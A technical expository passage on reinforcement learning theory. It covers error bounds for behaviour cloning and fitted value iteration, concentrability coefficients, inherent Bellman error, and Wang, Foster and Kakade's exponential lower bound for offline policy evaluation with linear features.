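The guarantee for conservative policy iteration can be arbitrarily better than the one for approximate policy iteration, because the data may cover the states that the optimal policy visits well but cover the states that other policies visit badly. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming achieves a similar guarantee without the extra iterations that conservative policy iteration needs, but storing every policy can take too much memory when γ is close to one. Scherrer also analyses a compromise that keeps only the latest m policies and cycles through them. His simulations supported these comparisons.

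### Imitation and the quadratic bound

The lemma also explains why the cost of copying an expert's recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning, can grow in proportion to H²ε. Let π_E be a deterministic expert and π̂ a deterministic learned policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. In the version for a fixed horizon, the loss from imitation is

Σ E_{π_E} [A_π̂(s_h, π_E(s_h))],

where the sum runs over the H steps. If the two policies agree in a state, the advantage there is zero. If they disagree, taking the expert's action once can improve the total reward by at most H. When π̂ disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the expert's states, each of the H terms is therefore at most εH on average, and the loss is at most H²ε.

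Suppose a car earns 1 unit of reward for each step it stays on a narrow road. At each step it leaves the road with probability 0.01, and it then stays in a ditch until the end. The expert never drives into the ditch, so the recorded runs contain no example of how to get out. Over 20 steps, the car loses about 2.0 units of reward on average. If it returned to the road immediately and lost only one unit per mistake, it would lose 0.2. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, report that Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed the loss can grow quadratically with the number of steps in a problem with just three states.

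Quadratic growth is much slower than geometric growth. Doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 steps multiplies the imitation bound by four, but it multiplies the bound from the error recursion by about a million if c = 2. A bad action in imitation can waste the rest of the run but cannot lose more than the reward available in that run, whereas an error in a bootstrapped value estimate has no such limit.

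Applying the lemma in the other direction shows when interaction with the expert helps. The loss also equals the total reward lost through the learned policy's actions in the states it visits, where the loss from each action is calculated as if the expert took over afterward. Foster and colleagues call the largest such loss from a single action the recoverability parameter. If this parameter is a small constant and the learned policy errs in a fraction ε of the states it visits, the total loss is at most of order Hε. The Dagger algorithm collects the necessary data by running the learned policy and asking the expert what it would do in each state.

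### When imitation depends less on the horizon

Foster and colleagues found that behaviour cloning can achieve linear error growth without further access to the expert. They trained the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to the probability it assigns to the expert's action. Their analysis compares entire runs of the learned policy with those of the expert, instead of bounding the error at each step and multiplying by the horizon.

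Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class of N policies, and the same parameters determine the policy at every step. With n recorded runs and a total reward between 0 and R, the loss is at most of order R · (log N)/n. If the total reward is scaled to a fixed range, this bound does not depend on the horizon H. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, R = H and the bound grows linearly with H. For H = 20, a million candidate policies and 1,000 runs, the bound is about 0.28, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 5.5 under the standard quadratic analysis.

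Foster and colleagues improve the guarantee for a given number of recorded runs, but the H²ε bound remains correct for a given error rate ε in the expert's states. Their improvement depends on sharing parameters across steps. A policy with separate parameters for each step must learn H different rules, which makes the bound quadratic in H again. With a stochastic expert, quadratic dependence is unavoidable in general when rewards accumulate at every step, even with shared parameters. A condition similar to recoverability makes the dependence linear.

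Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, training imitators on runs of different lengths and rescaling the rewards to remove the effect of longer runs. The loss did not increase with the horizon in either task, and it fell slightly in BeamRider. In simplified language-generation experiments, performance was also largely independent of the horizon, though less clearly. The main theorems assume that the policy class contains the expert. Foster and colleagues still expect offline imitation to be unstable in some real applications, and consider existing theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain when this happens.

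## Munos and Szepesvári's bounds for fitted value iteration

Kakade's guarantees cover algorithms that change the policy slowly or learn a separate rule for each step, and fitted value iteration does neither. It can diverge, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem shows, but practitioners often found that it worked well. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) tried to explain when to expect good performance. Their bound depends on how strongly policies can concentrate on states that are rare in the data, and on how far a backup can take a function outside the function class.

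### From the largest error to the average error

The p-norm of an error is the pth root of the average of its pth power. For p = 2 it is the root mean square, which least-squares regression keeps small, and as p grows it approaches the maximum norm. One can always convert a maximum-norm bound to the p-norm, but with N equally weighted states the converted bound is up to N^(1/p) times as large, or 1,000 times for a million states and p = 2. In *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, Munos (2007) considers the converted bound far too loose for large problems.

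In 2003, Munos found a way to avoid the conversion for approximate policy iteration. He assumed that no action leads to any state with probability greater than C times that state's share of the data. He could then bound the loss of the learned policies using the average errors that regression controls. He later extended the analysis to value iteration, still assuming a known model. *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* (Szepesvári and Munos, 2005) replaced the model with a simulator and added bounds on the number of samples. The 2008 paper is the full version of that work.

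The argument rests on a simple inequality. Suppose an error u at each state is at most the average of another error v over the states that follow. Let ρ be the distribution of starting states and μ the distribution of the data. If the distribution of the following states is nowhere more than C times μ, then

‖u‖_{p,ρ} ≤ C^(1/p) · ‖v‖_{p,μ}.

This holds because the pth power of an average never exceeds the average of the pth powers, and an average over the following states is at most C times the average over the data. With C = 4 and p = 2, the root mean square error at most doubles. If ρ and μ are both the long-run distribution of a single policy, C is 1, and the inequality reduces to the one behind Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's on-policy proof. Munos extended the argument to many policies at once.

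### Following one fitting error

In each round, Munos and Szepesvári's algorithm draws N states from μ and simulates every action M times at each one. It averages the reward plus the discounted value of the next state for each action, takes the highest average at each state as that state's target, and fits V_{k+1} to the N targets. The fitting error in round k is ε_k = TV_k − V_{k+1}, where T is the exact Bellman backup.

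The maximum over actions makes errors hard to trace, so Munos and Szepesvári compare it with the backups of particular policies. Let P_π v be the average of v over the next states under policy π. Let π* be an optimal policy and π_k the greedy policy for V_k. At every state,

γP_{π_k}(V* − V_k) + ε_k ≤ V* − V_{k+1} ≤ γP_{π*}(V* − V_k) + ε_k.

The upper bound holds because π* chooses the best actions when the next states have their true values V*, but may choose worse ones when they have the values V_k. The lower bound holds because π_k is best for V_k but may not be best for V*. Both bounds contain only the new fitting error and an average of the old error, so each fitting error can be followed separately.

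Each later round of backups multiplies a fitting error by γ and averages it over the next states. After j rounds, the multiplier is γ^j and the average covers the states that some sequence of policies reaches in j steps. The final policy then acts on the flawed estimate at every step, which adds more transitions. A total of m transitions can arise in m ways, depending on how many come from the backups and how many from the final policy. The bound therefore gives a shift over m steps a weight proportional to m·γ^(m−1). These weights sum to 1/(1−γ)², the same factor as in the maximum-norm bound.

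Treating the m steps as a single transition keeps the error from compounding. If Munos's 2003 assumption holds with C = 5, then wherever the agent is after 19 steps, the 20th step alone ensures that the distribution of the final state is at most 5μ. For p = 2, the factor for all 20 steps together is therefore √5, or about 2.2. Multiplying a factor of √5 for each step would instead give about 9.8 million before discounting.

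### The race between shift and discount

The 2003 assumption excludes most deterministic problems. If an action leads to one particular state with certainty and the data cover N states evenly, C must be N. Szepesvári and Munos therefore use a weaker condition. Let c(m) be the largest ratio between the probability of being in a state after m steps and that state's share of the data, for a start drawn from ρ and any sequence of m policies. They then define the concentrability coefficient as a discounted average of these ratios:

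C_{ρ,μ} = (1 − γ)² Σ m γ^(m−1) c(m).

If the corridor with the charging dock has a million cells and the data is spread evenly over them, the 2003 assumption requires C to be a million. But if the robot's starting cell is also uniformly random, c(m) is at most 2m + 1, because the robot can be in a given cell after m steps only if it started within m cells of it. At γ = 0.95, the discounted average of c(m) is then at most 79, however long the corridor is. If ρ instead puts the robot in the same starting cell every time, a policy can lead it to a particular cell with certainty, and c(m) is again a million.

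The coefficient is finite only if γ^m shrinks faster than c(m) grows. If c(m) = r^m, it equals (1−γ)² r/(1−γr)² when γr < 1 and is infinite otherwise. The results for 5% growth per step (r = 1.05) are as follows.

| γ | Effective horizon | Concentrability coefficient | Multiplier on the fitting error (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.6 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.5 | 335 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 420 | 15,600 |
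| 0.99 | 100 | infinite | infinite |

The last column is 2γ/(1−γ)² times the square root of the coefficient, as in the final bound. At this growth rate, the bound gives no guarantee once the effective horizon reaches 21 steps. Munos and Szepesvári relate the growth rate of c(m) to the top-Lyapunov exponent, which measures how sensitive a dynamical system is to its starting conditions. They interpret a finite coefficient as a weak form of stability. Noise in the transitions helps because it stops policies from steering the agent precisely.

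In a finite state space where the data include every state, c(m) never exceeds one divided by the smallest share of any state in the data, which is N if the data are uniform. This cap can still be very large. If c(m) grows by 5% per step until it reaches a cap of one million, the coefficient at γ = 0.99 is about 260,000. Its square root is about 510, so the new analysis only about halves the crude conversion factor of 1,000.

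The definition of c(m) is also pessimistic because, unlike the mismatch ratio for conservative policy iteration, it allows any sequence of policies, including ones the algorithm would never produce.

### Inherent Bellman error and Bellman completeness

So far, the argument takes the size of each fitting error as given. In a divergent method, the fitting errors themselves grow from round to round, so a bound must limit them whatever the current estimate is. Munos and Szepesvári do this with the inherent Bellman error of a function class F, which is the largest distance from the backup of a function in F to the nearest function in F:

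d(TF, F) = max over f in F of [min over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖_{p,μ}].

Strictly, the maximum and minimum are a supremum and an infimum. Bellman completeness means this quantity is zero, so the backup of every function in the class is also in the class.

In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem, the class consists of all value pairs (w, 2w). With γ = 0.99 and equal data from both states, the root mean square distance from the backup of (1, 2) to the class is about 0.63. This distance grows in proportion to w, without limit, so the inherent Bellman error is infinite even though the class contains the true value function. Munos and Szepesvári point out that their bound correctly indicates possible divergence here and in Baird's example.

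Enlarging a function class can increase its inherent Bellman error. In the same problem, the class containing only (0, 0) is complete, because the backup of zero is zero. Adding the other multiples of (1, 2) destroys completeness, and adding all remaining pairs restores it. Realizability holds in all three cases. In ordinary regression, adding functions to a class can never increase its approximation error. Here, the class must also be able to represent the backup of each function added.

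Neither completeness nor a small concentrability coefficient is enough on its own. With equal data from both states, c(m) is at most 2, yet the iteration diverges because the class is not complete. With the complete class of all pairs but data only from state 1, c(m) is infinite and the regression never adjusts the estimate for state 2. The targets for state 1 depend on that arbitrary estimate, and the fitting error does not show the problem because it gives state 2 no weight.

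If the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly from state to state, the inherent Bellman error can be made small without knowing the true values. The backup of any function bounded by V_max is then Lipschitz, with a constant of at most L_r + γV_max·L_P, where L_r and L_P are the Lipschitz constants for the rewards and the transition probabilities. A class that can approximate every such Lipschitz function therefore has a small inherent Bellman error. Munos and Szepesvári use this to prove consistency, meaning that the loss tends to zero as the sample and the class grow at suitable rates. However, they measure differences between transition distributions by total variation, which excludes most deterministic problems. Deterministic transitions to two different states are as far apart as possible in total variation, even if the states are almost identical.

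The number of samples can also be very large. Munos and Szepesvári cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis for smooth problems on a d-dimensional cube. Any algorithm that guarantees an error of ε for all such problems needs on the order of 1/ε^d queries for some of them. For ε = 0.1 and ten dimensions, this is 10 billion queries, ignoring constants. The number of samples grows in the same way for averagers. Their guarantee requires only a good approximation of the true value function, but Munos and Szepesvári doubt that this is a great advantage, since the true value function is unknown and in either case the designer must rely on general properties such as smoothness.

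*Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) calls Bellman completeness a "seemingly strong" assumption but notes that it is common in analyses of offline reinforcement learning. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear features and data that cover only one good policy. Their algorithm performs at least as well as any well-covered policy when the inherent Bellman error is zero. When the error is positive, the loss grows with its square root, and their lower bound rules out the linear dependence that is common in other settings. For example, an inherent Bellman error of 0.0001 contributes a term proportional to 0.01.

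Reweighting the data can reduce the need for completeness when evaluating a fixed policy. In van der Laan and Kallus's error recursion, the term for incompleteness is multiplied by the error in the estimated weights, so it vanishes when the weights are exact. The remaining error comes from sampling noise and the function class's inability to represent the true values.

### The final bound

For the version of the algorithm that draws new samples in every round, Munos and Szepesvári prove that, with high probability, the final greedy policy loses at most

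2γ/(1−γ)² · C_{ρ,μ}^(1/p) · d(TF, F) + O(γ^K · V_max) + sampling error

compared with the optimal policy, where the loss is also a p-norm, weighted by ρ. For p = 1 it is the expected loss from a start drawn from ρ.

More computation and more samples can reduce every term except the approximation term. Its multiplier includes the square of the effective horizon and C^(1/p), where C is the concentrability coefficient. As p tends to infinity, C^(1/p) tends to one if C is finite, and the term becomes the familiar maximum-norm bound. For the corridor at γ = 0.95, with C = 79 and p = 2, the multiplier is about 6,800. With an inherent Bellman error of 0.001, the term is therefore 6.8, although no policy can earn more than 1. The bound grows polynomially with the effective horizon, roughly as its 2.5th power in this case, but it is useful only if the function class is very nearly complete.

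The iteration term comes from the arbitrary starting function, whose influence shrinks by a factor of γ each round. For a fixed budget of samples, the best number of rounds K is roughly proportional to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

The sampling error has one part of order (D/N)^(1/(2p)), ignoring logarithms, where D measures the complexity of the function class, and another of order 1/√M. The second part arises because the maximum of several noisy averages is biased upwards. Suppose two actions are both worth zero, and a single simulation of each returns +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two results is 0.5 on average, and bootstrapping passes this bias to other states. Repeating each simulation reduces the bias but leaves fewer samples for new states. With the best division of n samples and p = 2, the sampling error falls as n^(−1/6), compared with n^(−1/4) for ordinary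 regression under a similar proof. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many samples instead of 16. Munos and Szepesvári expected that fitting Q instead of V could avoid the need for these extra samples.

Munos and Szepesvári also analysed a version of fitted value iteration that reuses one sample in every round. Reuse makes the errors in successive rounds depend on each other, which could amplify them. They found no serious harm, and concluded that reuse is preferable when γ is close to one, because a long horizon requires many rounds and drawing new samples for each would leave every round with only a small share of the total.

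The guarantee requires discounting. Munos and Szepesvári contrast their result with a 2005 analysis by Murphy, who used recorded runs to study undiscounted problems with a fixed horizon. The number of samples in her bound grows exponentially with the horizon. Munos and Szepesvári left open whether stability requires a finite inherent Bellman error and whether the concentrability condition could be relaxed.

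### The replacement problem

Munos and Szepesvári tested the algorithm on a problem with a known solution. The state x is the accumulated use of a product, such as the mileage of a car. In each period, the owner either keeps the product and pays 4x for maintenance or replaces it for 30. Use increases by a random amount averaging 2 per period, and γ is 0.6. The optimal policy is to replace the product once x exceeds about 4.87. The true value falls from about −18.7 for a new product to −48.7 at this threshold and then stays constant, because a replacement costs the same however worn the product is.

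Munos and Szepesvári limited x to the range from 0 to 10 and sampled states uniformly from it. The transition density is then never more than five times the sampling density, so the concentrability coefficient is at most 5. For p = 2, the bound multiplies the inherent Bellman error by about 17.

In the first experiment, Munos and Szepesvári fitted polynomials of increasing degree over 20 rounds and averaged the largest value error over 100 runs. The error fell as the degree increased, because richer classes approximate the backups better, and then rose because of overfitting. More samples reduced the overfitting. Both results agree with the bound. They plotted the value error because the policy's loss fell too quickly to be interesting.

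The second experiment compared new samples with reused ones, using polynomials of degree 5 and 10 rounds. One version simulated each action 10 times at 100 new states in every round. The other simulated each action 100 times at 100 states and reused those results in every round, so the total number of simulations was the same. Over 50 runs, reuse hardly changed the average error but made the estimates much less variable. In both versions, the error was largest near the threshold, where the true value function has a kink, and near the ends of the range.

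Polynomials were stable here, although Boyan and Moore's quadratic regression diverged on the gridworld. The algorithm cut off any estimate above a fixed limit, which rules out unbounded divergence, but it did so only when the polynomial degree was very high for the number of samples. However, the problem is easy because the effective horizon is only 2.5 steps and the transitions are noisy. The experiment therefore supports the analysis of sampling and function classes but barely tests the effect of a long horizon.

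### Later rounds and a softer ratio

The 2008 bound uses the largest fitting error in any round and the worst density ratio at any state. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) relaxes both. The earlier proof weighted the fitting error of round k in proportion to γ^(K−k−1), but then replaced all the errors with their maximum. The 2010 bound keeps the weights. At γ = 0.95, an error 20 rounds before the last counts about 36% as much as one in the last round, and an error 100 rounds before it counts 0.6% as much.

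It therefore makes sense to use more samples or a more powerful approximator in later rounds. Farahmand and colleagues tested this on a chain of 100 states with two actions, collecting new data every 20 rounds. One schedule used the same number of samples each time, and the other increased the number steadily. The constant schedule used about 0.1% more samples in total, but the increasing schedule produced a clearly smaller error in Q. The test used a table of values, so it shows the effect of sampling noise but not of errors from function approximation.

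Errors from early iterations fade only because of discounting. In a problem with a fixed horizon and no discount, the first regression estimates values for the last step, and its error can affect the whole plan without shrinking.

The second improvement replaces the largest density ratio with the root mean square of the ratio over the data. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in a state that makes up only 0.01% of the data. The largest ratio is 100, but the root mean square ratio is about 1.4 because the state has little weight in the data. Farahmand and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chain of 1,000 states and a policy that drifts towards one end. As the probability that the agent is in the last state approaches 1, the largest ratio approaches 1,000, while the root mean square ratio approaches √1,000, or about 32.

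For N equally weighted states, the worst-case multiplier on the root mean square fitting error falls from order N^(1/2) to order N^(1/4). With a million states, it falls from 1,000 to about 32, ignoring factors that depend on the horizon. The new coefficient for value iteration also restricts the choice of policies much more. It involves a single policy followed by an optimal one, and the first policy must be the same for every number of steps, whereas c(m) allows a new worst-case sequence of policies for each m. In some problems, this change alone can shrink the coefficient by an arbitrarily large factor.

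The bound still requires the data to include every state that the relevant policies can reach. If a policy reaches a set of states that never appears in the data, both the largest ratio and its root mean square are infinite. Farahmand and colleagues note that these coefficients, like the earlier ones, are difficult to compute in general, and that how they change with the number of steps remains an open question.

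## The exponential lower bound of Wang, Foster and Kakade

Munos and Szepesvári's guarantee requires a function class that is nearly closed under backups and data that include every state the relevant policies can reach. Ordinary linear regression needs neither condition. In 2019, Chen and Jiang left open whether offline reinforcement learning could also succeed with only realizability and a reasonable condition on the data. A year later, Wang and colleagues showed that it cannot with linear features.

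Wang, Foster and Kakade made both assumptions as favourable as possible. They required the Q-function of every policy to be linear in the d features, whereas realizability usually concerns a single value function. No feature vector is longer than 1, and the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is 1/d at every step. This is the largest possible value, because the d eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the feature vectors, which is at most 1. The task is only to evaluate a given policy from fixed data.

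When H = 1, this is ordinary regression. With d = 8, about 800 samples reduce the squared error in the weights to 0.01, ignoring constants. For longer plans, Wang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, there is a problem satisfying both assumptions where it needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. For d = 8 and H = 20, the bound is 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion samples.

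Earlier exponential lower bounds mostly relied on enormous state spaces. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) hides a single reward among the 2^(H−1) end states of a binary tree, so an agent must search almost all of them. Its features also represent the Q-functions only approximately, and the proof depends on this. The 2020 construction has exactly linear Q-functions, two actions and only (d/2 + 1)·H states, or 100 states for d = 8 and H = 20, so the difficulty does not come from a large search.

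### The hard instance

With d = 8, each of the 20 levels has four ordinary states and one special state. Action 1 leads from any state to the special state of the next level. Action 2 leads from an ordinary state to the ordinary state with the same number in the next level, and from a special state to the next special state. A run that enters a special state therefore stays in special states until the end. The policy to be evaluated starts in the special state of the first level.

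At each level, the eight combinations of an ordinary state and an action have eight perpendicular feature vectors of length 1. Call the four vectors for action 1 e₁ to e₄. The special state has the same features for both actions:

φ(special) = ½(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄).

This vector also has length 1. A linear function must give the special state half the sum of the four ordinary values for action 1, which is twice their average.

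The rewards depend on a number r₀, which is either 0 or 2^−20 (about one in a million). Ordinary states give no reward before the last level. At the last level, each gives +1 with probability (1 + r₀)/2 and −1 otherwise, so its average reward is r₀. The special state at level h gives a reward of r₀ · 2^(20−h), except at the last level, where it gives 2r₀. For r₀ = 2^−20, the values are as follows.

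| Level | Reward in the special state | Value of the special state | Value of action 1 in an ordinary state | Rewards in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0020 | 0.00098 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000019 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000019 | 0.00000095 | +1 or −1, averaging 0.00000095 |

The value of the special state doubles with each level back from the end, and the policy has value 1. If r₀ is 0, all the special states give no reward and the policy has value 0.

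Realizability holds for every policy. Action 1 leads into the special states, where the agent's choices make no difference, so its value is the same under every policy. At each level, this value is also the same in all four ordinary states and is half the value of the special state, as the features require. Before the last level, the value of action 2 depends on the policy, but action 2 has a separate feature in each of the four ordinary states, so a linear function can match any four values.

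The data at each level cover the eight ordinary state-action pairs equally, so every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 1/8, the best possible. Half the recorded transitions before the last level end in a special state, but none starts from one, so the dataset contains no rewards from the special states.

### Why no algorithm can do better

The features, the transitions and the distribution of states and actions in the data are the same for both values of r₀, and all recorded rewards before the last level are zero in both cases. The only evidence about r₀ is therefore the +1 and −1 rewards at level 20. Deciding whether the policy is worth 0 or 1 is the same problem as deciding whether a coin is fair or lands heads with probability 0.5000005.

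The average of n such rewards has a standard error of about 1/√n. The bias is detectable only when this error is about as small as r₀, so n must be of order 1/r₀², which is 4^20. A normal approximation gives the number of last-level samples needed to identify the correct case with probability 0.9. In the table, the instance is rebuilt for each horizon H, with r₀ equal to 0 or 2^−H.

| Horizon | Non-zero value of r₀ | Last-level samples needed |
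|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 6,700 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 6.9 million |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 7.2 trillion |

With a billion last-level samples and H = 20, the best possible test is correct about 50.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. This limit applies even to an algorithm designed with full knowledge of the construction except the value of r₀. Restricting estimates to between 0 and 1 would keep them from exploding but would not identify the right value. Solving for the values directly, which works in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem, would not help either, because the data contain almost no information about r₀.

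The rewards are tuned to make the value double at every level, so the theorem describes a worst case and does not indicate how often real problems resemble it. The features need less tuning. Wang and colleagues note that the ordinary feature vectors need only be nearly perpendicular, and that the special state can combine them with other coefficients if those coefficients have a large enough sum. If d = 2, each level has only one ordinary state, and the special state has the same value as action 1 in that state, so nothing is amplified.

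The bound also applies to finding a good policy. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Kakade, describes a reduction that adds a first decision between a fixed reward, say 0.5, and entering the hard instance. Entering is the better choice if the instance is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, and the wrong choice yields 0.5 less reward in either case. An algorithm that reliably chooses well could therefore tell the two cases apart.

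### Least-squares policy evaluation

The standard algorithm for this task, least-squares policy evaluation, shows how the error grows in practice. It is the fixed-horizon version of fitted Q-iteration for a given policy π, with linear features. At each level h, from last to first, it fits weights θ̂_h to bootstrapped targets from N recorded transitions, with a small penalty λ on large weights.

Suppose the four fitted weights for action 1 at level 20 of the hard instance are too high by e on average. The estimate for the special state at that level is then too high by 2e. Every target for action 1 at level 19 contains that estimate, so all four weights at level 19 are too high by 2e, and the estimate for the special state is too high by 4e. The error doubles at each earlier level, so at level 1 the estimate for the special state is too high by 2^20 · e.

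With a million samples per level, 500,000 last-level samples involve action 1, so e is typically about 0.0014. The final estimate is then typically wrong by about 1,500, although the true value is 0 or 1. All the noise comes from the last level, because earlier rewards and transitions in the data are deterministic. Without the penalty, the estimate is unbiased if the data cover every feature direction, and errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but the variance grows exponentially with the horizon.

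### The exact error formula

Wang and colleagues derive an equation for the error under realizability, where most earlier analyses give only an upper bound. Let Φ_h be the matrix whose N rows are the feature vectors of the recorded pairs at level h. Let Φ′_{h+1} contain the feature vectors of the recorded next states, each paired with the action that π would take there. With I as the identity matrix, define

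M_h = (Φ_hᵀΦ_h + λI)⁻¹ Φ_hᵀ Φ′_{h+1}.

This matrix performs one backup and one fit on an error. It takes an error in the weights at level h + 1, computes the resulting prediction errors at the next states, and regresses those on the features at level h. If u_h is the new error in the weights at level h, from noise and from the penalty, then

θ̂_h − θ_h = M_h(θ̂_{h+1} − θ_{h+1}) + u_h.

Unrolling this from the first level to the last gives

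θ̂_1 − θ_1 = u_1 + M_1u_2 + M_1M_2u_3 + … + M_1M_2⋯M_{H−1}u_H.

The error in the policy's estimated value is this vector multiplied by the features of the starting state and action. The formula is the error recursion from the background section with a matrix in place of the number c. An error that arises at the last level is multiplied by one matrix for each earlier level. A single M_h may enlarge errors in some directions and shrink them in others, so the total error depends on whether successive matrices enlarge errors in the same direction. They do in the hard instance, where every M_h doubles an error shared by the four weights for action 1 when each pair has the same amount of data and the penalty is negligible.

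In the discounted setting, every round uses the same matrix if the data stay the same, so its powers determine the outcome. Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, studied its large-sample version,

M = γ Σ_cov⁻¹ Σ_cr,

where Σ_cov is the feature covariance matrix and Σ_cr is the average product of the current features and the next ones under π. If every eigenvalue of M has an absolute value below one, fitted Q-iteration succeeds with enough data. If any is above one, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem with equal data, M is a single number, 6γ/5, which is the amplification factor they found.

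Perdomo and colleagues also proved that least-squares temporal difference learning, which solves for the weights directly, requires only that no eigenvalue of M equals one. This condition is strictly weaker, and the two-state problem satisfies it at γ = 0.99, where M is 1.188. If the condition fails, a broad class of linear estimators cannot find the value function even with unlimited data. With a fixed horizon and separate weights at each level, solving directly has no such advantage. The equations determine the last weights first and each earlier set from the one after it, which is the same calculation as least-squares policy evaluation.

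### Low distribution shift

One way to control the product of matrices is to keep the data close to the states and actions that π produces. Let Λ_h be the feature covariance matrix of the data at level h. Let Λ′_h be the corresponding matrix for the pairs the algorithm has to predict there, which come from taking a recorded action at level h − 1 and then following π for one step. At level 1, the only such pair is the starting state with the policy's action. Wang and colleagues assume that for some constant C_h ≥ 1,

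Λ′_h ≤ C_h Λ_h,

which means that C_hΛ_h − Λ′_h has no negative eigenvalue. Equivalently, for any error in the weights, the average squared prediction error on the pairs to be predicted is at most C_h times the average on the data. Each level can therefore multiply a squared error by C_h, and an error by √C_h.

With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the squared error in the policy's value is then at most

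(C_1 · C_2 ⋯ C_H) · dH⁵ · √(d log(dH/δ)/N).

If every C_h is 1.05, the product over 20 levels is about 2.7, but if every C_h is 2, it is about a million. Under this bound, N must grow with the square of the product to offset it, although Wang and colleagues remark that further conditions on the data would improve the dependence on N. If every C_h is 1 + 1/H, the product stays below 2.72 for any horizon H, as with the extrapolation coefficient of Zanette and colleagues.

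But the other factors are large. For d = 8, H = 20 and a product of 2.7, the formula requires on the order of 10^21 samples to reduce the squared error to 0.01 with δ = 0.1. This is far more than the trillions in the lower bound, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing how the error depends on the shift.

If π always takes action 2 in the hard instance, C_h is 4 at every level after the first, because half the pairs to be predicted contain special states. At the first level, C_1 is 8, because the only pair to be predicted contains the special starting state. The product of these constants is 8 · 4^19, or twice 4^20, which matches the lower bound up to a factor of two. If the data instead came from π, Λ′_h and Λ_h would be equal and every C_h would be 1, which is the fixed-horizon counterpart of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's on-policy result.

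The best possible feature coverage guarantees only that C_h is at most d. Every direction then has a weight of 1/d in the data, while the state-action pairs to be predicted may all lie in a single direction, which then has a weight of 1. In one regression, this mismatch multiplies the squared error by at most d, which is harmless, but over H levels the guarantee allows a factor of d^H.

### Policy completeness

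The other condition, policy completeness, restricts the features but not the distribution shift. It requires Bellman completeness only for the policy π being evaluated, so the backup under π of any linear function within the permitted range of values is also linear.

The hard instance violates completeness. Suppose the estimated value of the next special state is v. After a backup, action 1 is worth v in all four ordinary states before the last level, so a linear function must give the special state 2v. But the backup gives the special state its reward plus v. These values agree only if the reward equals v, which holds only when v is the correct value. Completeness would require them to agree for every v, so no choice of rewards could make these features and transitions complete.

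When completeness holds, the expected targets at each level are linear in the features, even if the estimate used to compute them is wrong. Regression with full feature coverage therefore recovers the exact backup of that estimate at every state, including states missing from the data, up to sampling error. The exact backup is a non-expansion in the maximum norm, so existing errors do not grow, and the new errors add up over the levels.

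Wang and colleagues cite Chen and Jiang for the resulting guarantee. The number of samples needed is polynomial in the horizon, the number of features, the inverse of the desired accuracy and the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue. Feature coverage is therefore sufficient with completeness, though not with realizability alone. However, completeness is hard to arrange, since adding features can destroy it.

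### A second instance with sparse rewards

Wang and colleagues built a second instance to rule out two features of the first as the cause of the result. In the first instance, the data come from a distribution chosen for each level, which need not match the behaviour of any policy, and only the rewards are noisy. In the second, one fixed policy collects the data and the randomness is in the transitions. This change required weakening realizability to cover only the evaluated policy. They could also no longer show that every policy is hard to evaluate, because the data reveal the value of the policy that collected them.

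With d = 10, there are ten actions. From the second level on, each level has four ordinary states, one special state, a "plus" state and a "minus" state. A run that enters a plus or minus state stays in states of that kind until the end, where the reward is +1 for plus and −1 for minus. All other states give zero reward.

The policy under evaluation always takes action 10. Its first action leads to the special state of level 2, and its second leads to plus with probability

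(1 + r₀ · 2^(H−2))/2

and otherwise to minus. If r₀ is 0, the two outcomes are equally likely and the policy is worth 0. If r₀ is 2^−(H−2), the plus state is certain and the policy is worth 1.

The policy that collects the data tries all ten actions at the start, but in a special state it chooses only among actions 1 to 4, each of which leads to a different ordinary state. Ordinary states lead back to the next special state, except at the second-to-last level, where they lead to plus with probability (1 + r₀)/2 and otherwise to minus. These are the only transitions in the data that depend on r₀. As before, the features of the untried action in the special state are half the sum of the four ordinary feature vectors, so its value must double with every level back.

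Telling the two cases apart again amounts to detecting a slightly biased coin. For H = 20, the bias is 2^−18, or about four in a million, and the number of samples needed is of order 4^18, or about 69 billion. In general, the argument gives a bound of (d/2 − 1)^(H−2), although the formal theorem states a lower exponent of H/2. Together, the instances show that small errors in estimated rewards and in estimated transition probabilities can both grow geometrically. The second instance also shows that this can happen even when the data are collected realistically, if the recorded policy never tries the action that matters.

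### Backups and rollouts

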